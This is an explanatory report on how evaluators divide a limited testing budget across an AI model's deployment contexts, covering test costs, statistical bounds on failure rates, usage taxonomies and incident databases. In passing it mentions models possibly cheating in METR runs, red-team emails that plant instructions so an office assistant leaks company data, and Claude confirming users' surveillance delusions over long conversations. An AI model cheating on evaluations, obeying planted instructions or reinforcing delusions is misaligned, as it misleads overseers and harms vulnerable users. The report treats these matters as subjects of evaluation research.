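# Allocating a limited evaluation budget across the many contexts a model is deployed in

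## What is being divided, and for what purpose

People use a single general-purpose AI model for thousands of purposes. The same model repairs a programmer's code, drafts a letter to a landlord, explains a blood test and replies to someone who writes that they cannot go on. Developers evaluate the model before they release it and again when they change it, by sending it questions or tasks and having a person or another model judge the responses. Outside auditors do the same, usually with less access. Nobody can test every use thoroughly, so somebody has to decide how many tests go to code, how many to medical questions and how many to people in crisis. When evaluators use a standard benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), its mix of tasks determines that allocation by default. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) points out that standard benchmarks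 test a harmless lookup as often as an irreversible payment.

### Why the budget runs out

An evaluation budget consists of the model queries, grading, expert hours and calendar time available for testing. A single chat reply is cheap, but costs rise when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools to finish one task. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from video, reports a cost of about $9,700 in model fees to run nine systems once on its 222 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 cost about $14 per attempt. On a broader set of tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, reported that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at its highest effort setting, a fifth more than its predecessor. At that price, 10,000 tests would cost $37,600.

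One run per task is rarely enough, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, and running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. But the article also reports that on one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. Refusals of harmful requests vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, differed from the majority verdict over twenty responses for about 7.5% of prompts.

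Grading the results adds to the cost. PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate published machine-learning research, costs $66 per paper to grade with OpenAI's o3-mini and would cost about $830 with the larger o1. Specialised questions often need human experts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that developers pay these costs repeatedly, from early training through to monitoring after release. Some tests are also expensive to write. The head of one evaluation company told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require his team to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

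An evaluator can run out of time while it still has money to spend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that measuring the length of tasks an AI agent can complete takes six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of the weeks they used to get, and that they often share one rate-limited connection with other testers.

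### Contexts, failures and harm

A model's deployment context is a combination of use case, user group and product setting. For example, health questions from the public in a chat app are a different context from the same questions asked by nurses in a hospital's software. A context's share of use is the fraction of all real conversations or tasks that fall in it.

The failure rate of a context is the probability that one use there produces a defined unwanted behaviour. The rate depends on how that behaviour is defined. A stricter grader flags borderline responses and so raises the rate without any change in the model, as Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published report on Claude 2, an early model, which gave five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four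 of the prompts, about 1.2%, were flagged as harmful. The failure rate per response, which is the rate a user experiences, cannot be calculated from the published figures.

Severity is how much harm one failure does, on a stated scale. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, who study an airline-booking agent, score a failed lookup 1 and a failed irreversible action 5. People disagree about how to set such scores, and whether to use them at all. Once someone has set them, the expected harm of a model is the sum over all contexts:

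expected harm = Σ (share of use × failure rate × severity)

An example with invented numbers shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a developer can afford to grade 10,000 conversations and has sorted its model's use into four contexts.

| Context | Share of use | Failure rate | Severity | Failures per 10,000 real conversations | Harm per 10,000 real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
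| Coding | 60% | 0.1% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Everyday writing and questions | 30% | 0.5% | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Health and personal advice | 9% | 2% | 10 | 18 | 180 |
| People in acute distress | 1% | 5% | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| All contexts | 100% | 0.44% | | 44 | 701 |

Coding accounts for most of the conversations but less than 1% of the harm. People in acute distress account for 1% of the conversations, 5 of the 44 failures, and 71% of the harm. The 71% depends heavily on the severity score. If the distress context were scored 10 instead of 100, it would account for about 20% of the harm, and health advice would account for most of it.

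The table also includes failure rates, which real testers don't know in advance because the tests are meant to measure them. A developer can count its traffic and argue about severity, but it has to guess the failure rates when it splits the budget.

### Three purposes, three splits

Software engineers had to separate the aims of testing long before language models existed. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which measures how reliable the software already is. Operational testing requires drawing tests at random from real use, which debug methods tend not to do. Evaluating a model deployed in many contexts has a further aim, which is to show that the model performs acceptably in each context on its own.

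A developer who first wants to know the fraction of all conversations in which the model fails should use tests that resemble real use. Giving each context tests in proportion to its share of use means 6,000 conversations on coding, 3,000 on everyday questions, 900 on health and 100 on acute distress. The developer would expect to see about 44 failures and could estimate the overall rate, 0.44%, to within about 0.13 percentage points either way. The distress context has little effect on this estimate. If its failure rate doubled to 10%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.49%, a change smaller than the margin of error. The developer can make the estimate more precise by moving some tests to contexts whose outcomes vary more, as in Neyman allocation, but the allocation still depends heavily on share of use.

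Finding failures calls for nearly the opposite. An engineer looking for faults to repair learns little from a conversation that goes well, so tests should go where failures are likely and serious. If the developer knew the table in advance and spent all 10,000 conversations on acute distress, it would find about 500 failures instead of 44. But many would probably come from the same fault, and none would concern code or medicine, so testing only one context is a poor plan even when the goal is to find failures.

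Experiments also show that the best way to choose tasks depends on whether the aim is to estimate an agent's success rate or to find its failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of picking a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks. The best method for estimating the success rate sorted tasks into categories and took one from each in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, this method cut the cost of testing one agent from $225 to $47, and its estimate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full result. Having a separate model predict which tasks were hard worked better for finding failures. Of the tasks chosen that way, 53.0% exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks chosen at random. Using the 53.0% as an estimate of the agent's overall failure rate would therefore overstate that rate almost twofold.

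The gap widens when failures are weighted by severity. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 recorded trials of their airline agent under different rules for choosing the next trial. With 50 trials, a rule that used severity and was updated after each result found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. An even split found 25%, partly because a third of its trials went to scenarios in which the agent never failed.

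Those savings come from leaving some scenarios almost untested, which doesn't work if the aim is to show that every context is acceptable. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a little-tested scenario as "verified safe". Averaging across contexts doesn't help either, because good performance in coding doesn't help a person in distress. Each context needs enough tests to rule out a failure rate above an agreed limit, and the number of tests depends on that limit, not on the context's share of use.

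### What a clean result shows

How many tests is enough? Suppose a tester runs n independent tests in a context and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the largest rate still standing is the one for which

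(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting operations with no complications, and said it holds for n above 30. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

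Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited AdvBench set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. If it gives none to 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. A model that fails once in a thousand times would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 2,995 tests, compared with 299 for a model that fails once in a hundred times. Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many tests.

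In the running example, the proportional split allocates 100 conversations to people in acute distress. If the true failure rate is 5%, those 100 will include at least one failure 99.4% of the time, so they are enough to discover that something is wrong. If the developer then repairs the model, runs another 100 and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. That still allows three failures in every hundred conversations, in the context where a failure does the most damage.

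Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure in each context. The four contexts would need 12,000, and the developer has 10,000. A uniform limit may not be right either. If 0.1% is tolerable at severity 1, holding the distress context to the same harm per conversation requires a limit of 0.001%, which would take 300,000 conversations without a failure to show. Comparing two models is even harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability needs roughly 3,700 prompts for each model.

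All these figures assume independent tests. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well tends to handle the others well too. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 conversations carry about as much information as 880 independent ones.

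A larger assumption is that the tests resemble what users do. The 3/n bound holds for the kind of conversations the tester sampled, and without further argument it places no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those benchmarks imitate attackers, so they are partly meant to differ from ordinary queries, and Kaur had no comparable collection of real attacks to measure them against. Still, a developer has to know what its users use the model for before it can conclude anything about them from a test run with no failures.

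## Dividing a model's use into contexts

A developer can assign tests only to the contexts it has listed, so it has to decide which contexts to list. Suppose the developer in the running example had grouped people in acute distress with everyone else who asks for health and personal advice. The merged context would have 10% of use, and a proportional split would give it 1,000 conversations. About 100 of those would still come from people in distress. But the developer would see only 23 failures in a context with a single severity score, and would have no reason to look more closely at the 100 conversations that account for most of the harm.

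### Lists written in advance

Many evaluators start from a list that somebody wrote before looking at any conversations. It may name hazards such as fraud and self-harm, or a company's products, or occupations.

Red teams usually begin with hazards, writing a threat model that describes the system, its weaknesses and the situations in which those weaknesses might cause harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that reviewed 23 red-teaming tools, notes that the threat model limits what testers try and what they count as harmful. For example, one kind of tool hides malicious instructions in emails to see whether an office assistant will leak company data. The tool's results are poor evidence about whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure while working for an honest user.

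Use at work is convenient to divide into contexts because labour economists already have standard lists of work tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests into 165 standard activities. Sorting by the user's own job would work less well. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages from American ChatGPT users concerned the tasks of some other occupation. A developer that tested contract questions only in a product for lawyers would miss shop owners asking about a lease, who are less likely than lawyers to spot a mistake. Activities can also be too broad. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the largest category of American work requests, at 21.6%, is making decisions, which could include both choosing a font and choosing whom to dismiss.

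Dividing a model's use by product is informative because people use the same model differently in different products. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation in its chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session had a single human prompt, which leaves the user fewer chances to correct the model.

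### What people use assistants and agents for

A fixed list of labels lets a developer track changes in use over time. OpenAI has a model classify a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month, using 23 labels grouped into seven topics. Rijo (2026) reviewed the results in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
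|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related requests on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

An evaluator who still used the 2024 shares would give programming about three times as many tests as its current share warrants, and media less than a quarter as many. The largest topic, practical guidance, needs splitting because it combines health questions with tutoring and how-to advice.

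The figures cover only adults on individual plans, so a developer cannot use them to work out what share of conversations comes from teenagers. They also exclude business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and people who opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. Some of the fall in programming may be a move to Codex.

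Anthropic classified Claude chat and Cowork conversations by what each one produced. Explanations were the most common output (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and technical work made up about a sixth. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's February data that coding was 35% of use on Claude.ai. Part of the difference may be because coding was moving to other products at the time, but the two counts also classify conversations differently, one by output and the other by task. The Decoder also reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, so testing only those ten would leave out about four-fifths of use.

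The mix of tasks is different for agents. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* that, in a November study of how researchers use Claude, Anthropic found that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions.

Each context's share of use also varies by time and place. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support and medical information. A sample drawn on a Tuesday would give those contexts too little weight. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests made up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

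### Lists drawn from conversations

Evaluators can instead derive the contexts from what users write. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this without having staff read the conversations.

Clio begins by extracting features, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets, from each conversation. Claude answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants and what language they use. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

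The next step is to group the summaries into clusters. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. An analyst sets the number of clusters, k, which can be in the thousands. The k-means algorithm places k centre points, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

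Claude then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description, leaving out private details. Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, and groups those again, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings. In one example, a player of an online game asked why their crew should play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio put the question in a cluster about gaming strategy, but its top-level heading was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". An evaluator who allocated tests by the top headings alone would learn little about what such users want.

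Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, so a developer can afford to repeat it. To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. On harmful topics its accuracy was 84%, though part of the drop probably came from Claude's reluctance to write or describe such material.

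Clustering found contexts that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers handled badly. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, a use most people would list as harmless. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applicants' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

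Still, a clustered list depends on human choices too. Clustering by topic groups conversations differently than clustering by how users write prompts. The analyst also picks the number of clusters, k, which has no correct value because conversations don't fall into sharply separate groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that differences in size may be random. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

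Cluster sizes are therefore a poor way to estimate shares of use. Anthropic recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories, and using clusters to understand what each category contains. A developer can combine the two by clustering conversations to discover contexts, listing those contexts, and then counting the conversations in each.

### What the privacy threshold hides

To protect users, Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. If the minimum is T conversations and the sample contains n, a context whose share of use is below T/n will usually not appear as a cluster of its own. For example, if the minimum were 100 and the sample contained 250,000 conversations, the cut-off would be 0.04%. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, a context just below the cut-off would still have almost 40,000 conversations a week.

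Combinations of uncommon attributes are lost first. In the running example, 1% of conversations come from people in acute distress. If 1% of those conversations are in a particular language, they make up one conversation in 10,000, or 25 in the sample. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small, so these conversations may remain in a mixed cluster, but nobody reading its description would know they were there.

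Tamkin and colleagues explain that this threshold does not apply to a small number of authorised safety staff at Anthropic, who can see small clusters and trace them to individual accounts. Even with this access, Clio is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

Outside researchers see less of a model's use than its developer does. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot this spring in which three research groups studied Claude usage through the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford lab asked what work people delegate and who directs it, and found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. An Oxford lab asked how users felt and how Claude behaved, and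 METR asked how much time coding agents save. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts but not the conversations themselves, and the samples included no business or API customers (those who connect their own software to Claude).

The groups could test the wording of their questions only on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased. It also warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no "nothing notable" option, Claude will find a fault in every one. A list of risky contexts based on those answers would be far too long.

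Anthropic redacted or removed 1.9% of clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR before sharing the rest. The affected clusters covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. Anthropic shared most clusters that described misuse but withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. There is a good reason not to publish such descriptions, but an auditor looking for failures would want to read them first. Privacy testers at Imperial College London also linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. This would hide more small contexts from outsiders.

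### Three thousand cells

Even a short list of attributes produces many contexts. Twenty use cases, 30 languages and 5 user groups give 3,000 combinations, or cells. Thirty languages is a realistic number, since people answered the interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* in 70. Adding product settings would multiply the number of cells again.

If the developer spreads 10,000 tests evenly, each cell gets three or four. Three tests without a failure only give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate, which is almost useless. Lowering the bound to 0.1% in every cell would take about nine million tests.

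Evaluators can merge cells in which the model fails in the same way and about equally often. If ten cells of equal size share a single failure rate, 300 tests without a failure in each cell count as 3,000 tests of that rate, and its upper bound falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the rates differ, the lower bound of 0.1% applies only to their average, which could be 0.1% even if nine cells had a rate of zero and the tenth had a rate of 1%.

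Before merging cells, the developer needs evidence beyond a shared topic that the model fails at similar rates in each. A small pilot rarely provides it, because with 50 tests per cell, failure rates of 1% and 3% produce on average 0.5 and 1.5 failures, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The case for merging therefore has to rest partly on knowing why the model fails or on a longer record from earlier versions. The failures should also be similarly severe, or merging the cells will repeat the mistake of grouping distress with general health advice.

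Another way, which software engineers call pairwise testing, is to test every pair of attributes instead of every combination. The example below has three use cases, three languages and three user groups, which make 27 combinations. Each entry is the user group to test.

| | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Teenagers | Adults under 65 | Over-65s |
| Health | Adults under 65 | Over-65s | Teenagers |
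| Tutoring | Over-65s | Teenagers | Adults under 65 |

These nine cells include every pairing of use case with language, use case with user group, and language with user group. The same method works for the 3,000 cells. There are 600 pairs of use case and language, so covering them takes at least 600 cells. An evaluator can cover all three kinds of pairing with exactly 600 by numbering the use cases and languages, adding the two numbers for each pair, and using the remainder after dividing by 5 to pick the user group. Every group then appears with every use case and every language. With 10,000 tests, each of the 600 cells gets 16 or 17 tests, instead of the three or four it would get if the tests were spread across all 3,000.

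Pairwise testing is mainly useful for finding failures. It will reach a problem that arises whenever users discuss health in Hindi, but it will miss one that affects only teenagers who do so, because the table pairs health in Hindi only with over-65s. Testing an affected cell may also not reveal the failure, since a model that fails 5% of the time will pass 16 independent tests in a row 44% of the time. Because the method selects the 600 cells without regard to their share of use, their raw average is not an estimate of the overall failure rate. The developer also cannot declare the other 2,400 cells acceptable without assuming that no failure depends on three attributes at once.

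### Why capabilities need a different division

Some properties of a model don't need to be measured separately in each context. For example, evaluators can measure a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon once, by removing the safeguards, supplying good tools, letting experts refine the prompts and recording the best performance. That result serves as an upper limit for every context. If the model cannot do the task under those conditions, it is very unlikely to do it for a casual user of a chat app in any language, and the developer can spend little on testing for that hazard elsewhere. If it can, the developer has to check that the safeguards hold wherever a user might ask.

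If the evaluators measure the ceiling with poor prompts and conclude that the model lacks the ability, they will be wrong about all 3,000 cells. This is a reason to spend heavily on that measurement and to repeat it when a product gives the model new tools.

Refusals, safeguards and tone have no such ceiling. They can change with the language, the product's instructions and the person asking. A reply that suits a nurse may be wrong for a frightened patient. A refusal in English is weak evidence that the model will refuse in Swahili, so the developer has to test these behaviours separately in each context.

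Some indirect evidence suggests that the product matters even when the model stays the same. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that ran on Sonnet, a mid-range Claude model. The ratings measure delegation, not failure, but a model that makes more of the decisions has more opportunities to make a bad one. A developer that tested only the chat product would not see how the model handles those additional decisions.

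## Where the harms of deployed models occur

Records of real use can help a developer guess how often its model fails in each context and how much harm the failures do. Some researchers sample conversations and score each one, which gives a rate for each topic. Others collect news reports of harm, which gives only counts. The two kinds of record point to different parts of a model's use, and each misses harms that appear in the other.

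### Conversations that could lead users astray

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used Clio to study disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the researchers rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe.

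Distortion takes three forms. Reality distortion is mild if Claude leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. Value judgement distortion is severe when a user systematically hands moral questions over to Claude, and action distortion is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. In one group of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 times or more for fully written romantic messages, which they apparently sent with little or no change.

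Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The rates varied widely by topic.

| Domain | Conversations with moderate or severe potential in any form |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | below 1% |

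Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, and the riskier domains made up a much smaller share. Severe ratings were rare everywhere. The most common was severe reality distortion, found in 0.076% of conversations, so a proportional sample of 10,000 would contain about eight cases.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, not just the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, a user had taken an action that conflicted with their values, and often expressed regret ("it wasn't me"). Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

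The low rate for software applies only to disempowerment. A coding session that ended in insecure code or deleted files could still be rated "none". The screening step also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent. A developer can use the study to justify testing personal conversations more heavily than their share of use suggests, but would need other evidence before cutting its tests of coding.

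The ratings are fairly rough. Opus came within one level of human raters on a four-level severity scale more than 95% of the time, but that standard counts a severe conversation rated moderate as agreement. The screening step also dropped just over 10% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any measure.

Besides varying by topic, the potential for disempowerment rose with the user's vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The potential also tended to grow as a conversation went on. In one cluster, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance. A test with one question and one answer would be unlikely to reproduce this.

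User ratings are a poor guide to where conversations with disempowerment potential occur. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that focused its tests on the topics with the most complaints would therefore direct them away from these conversations. The same data showed disempowerment potential rising between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who give feedback may have changed over that time.

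### How often people in crisis use ChatGPT

Figures on people in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives estimates by user and by message.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

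For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

With 800 million weekly users, the first two rows come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. But a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thinking and one with signs of psychosis or mania. The running example uses a higher rate, with acute distress in 1% of conversations, although messages and conversations are different units.

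Rates this low are hard to measure. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages with suicidal signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, 500 would contain such signs. The detector would catch 450 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so the raw count would be almost three times the true number. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Staff can't check everything by hand either. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

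These figures measure share of use, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone in crisis. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, its main model at the time, cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic, but did not publish the rate before or after the update.

In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the newer tests, on emotional reliance and mental health, came from cases that existing models were handling badly, and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The remaining 9% therefore can't be taken as the failure rate for real users. What counts as a failure is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who judged the responses agreed with one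 another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The estimates date from October 2025, and the models have changed since. A year later, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported that OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use. An evaluator who graded only the model's replies would not notice that a parental alert had failed to go out, because the alert is a feature of the product.

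### What the incident collections contain

Incident collections start from reported harms. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the AI Incident Tracker, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Both collections use MIT's classification, which has seven domains divided into subdomains, so they can be compared.

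| Domain | MIT AI Incident Tracker | RiskNet (six most frequent subdomains only) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 37.9% | 29.9% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 21.0% | 19.8% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 16.2% | none in the top six |
| Misinformation | 13.1% | 11.1% |
| Privacy and security | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2.8% | none in the top six |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 1.6% | none in the top six |

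The match is approximate because RiskNet can give an incident several labels, and adding up the subdomains may count some incidents twice. Malicious actors still rank first in both collections. Only 42 of MIT's 1,498 incidents fall under human-computer interaction, the domain closest to disempowerment because it includes overreliance on AI.

RiskNet is much larger, but its percentages are less reliable than its size suggests. About two-thirds of its reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI. The software that assigned the subdomains scored 0.58 on F1, a measure of labelling accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally. RiskNet also tends to count one incident as several. In a test on news about 351 known incidents, its method produced 476.

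The MIT tracker also rates the severity of ten types of harm from 0 to 5. Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents scored 1 and only ten scored 5. Giudici and colleagues calculated two measures from these ratings that rank the harms in almost opposite orders. Malicious content scores highest for direct severity and environmental harm lowest, while their concentration index puts environmental harm first and malicious content last. The index is high when ratings cluster at any one level, and nearly all the ratings for environmental harm are at the bottom of the scale. Giudici and colleagues suggest the index could help to set priorities, but caution that a high value does not mean greater severity. An evaluator who wants to know where failures are worst should use the severity scores.

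The third collection, coded in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. The largest category of harm to individual children was damage to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents. Of these, 316 involved sexualisation and 131 sexual exploitation. Psychological harm came next with 409 incidents, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

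Jiao and colleagues also recorded the main thing that went wrong in each incident.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The study concludes that tests of the model alone cannot anticipate most of the documented harm. That conclusion depends partly on how the study classified failures. For example, it counts My AI, a chatbot that Snap put into an app with many young users, as a deployment failure. The chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but an evaluator who tested it as a 13-year-old would probably have found the problem. The example is a good argument for testing by deployment context, with the user group and product included. The coders' agreement on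 what had failed was also only just high enough to support tentative conclusions.

Other incidents involve systems that no chatbot test covers. At a high school near Baltimore, armed police handcuffed a student after an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun. All three collections cover every kind of AI, so a developer of a general-purpose model has to remove incidents involving other technology before using the counts.

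### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The number of incidents that reach a database depends on three things:

reported incidents = number of uses × failure rate × chance that a failure is reported

The databases record only the left-hand side. An evaluator would need both of the other quantities to calculate the failure rate, and nobody knows the chance of reporting.

Differences in how often failures are reported can reverse the ranking of contexts. In the running example, every 10,000 conversations produce 18 failures in health and personal advice and 5 in conversations with people in acute distress. If journalists heard of one in ten of the distress failures and one in a thousand of the health failures, the distress context would have about 28 times as many reported incidents, even though health advice has more than three times as many failures.

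News coverage of incidents is very uneven. In RiskNet, 30% of incidents rest on a single report, while the most-reported incident has 151. A database built from fewer sources would miss many of the single-report incidents. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents, relying on the media also gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

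Company filings do little to fill the gap. Companies must describe risks that matter to investors in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with these filings and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings mentioned the general type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of reliable information. An evaluator who used filings to correct for bias in press coverage would add another bias, towards harms that cost the company money.

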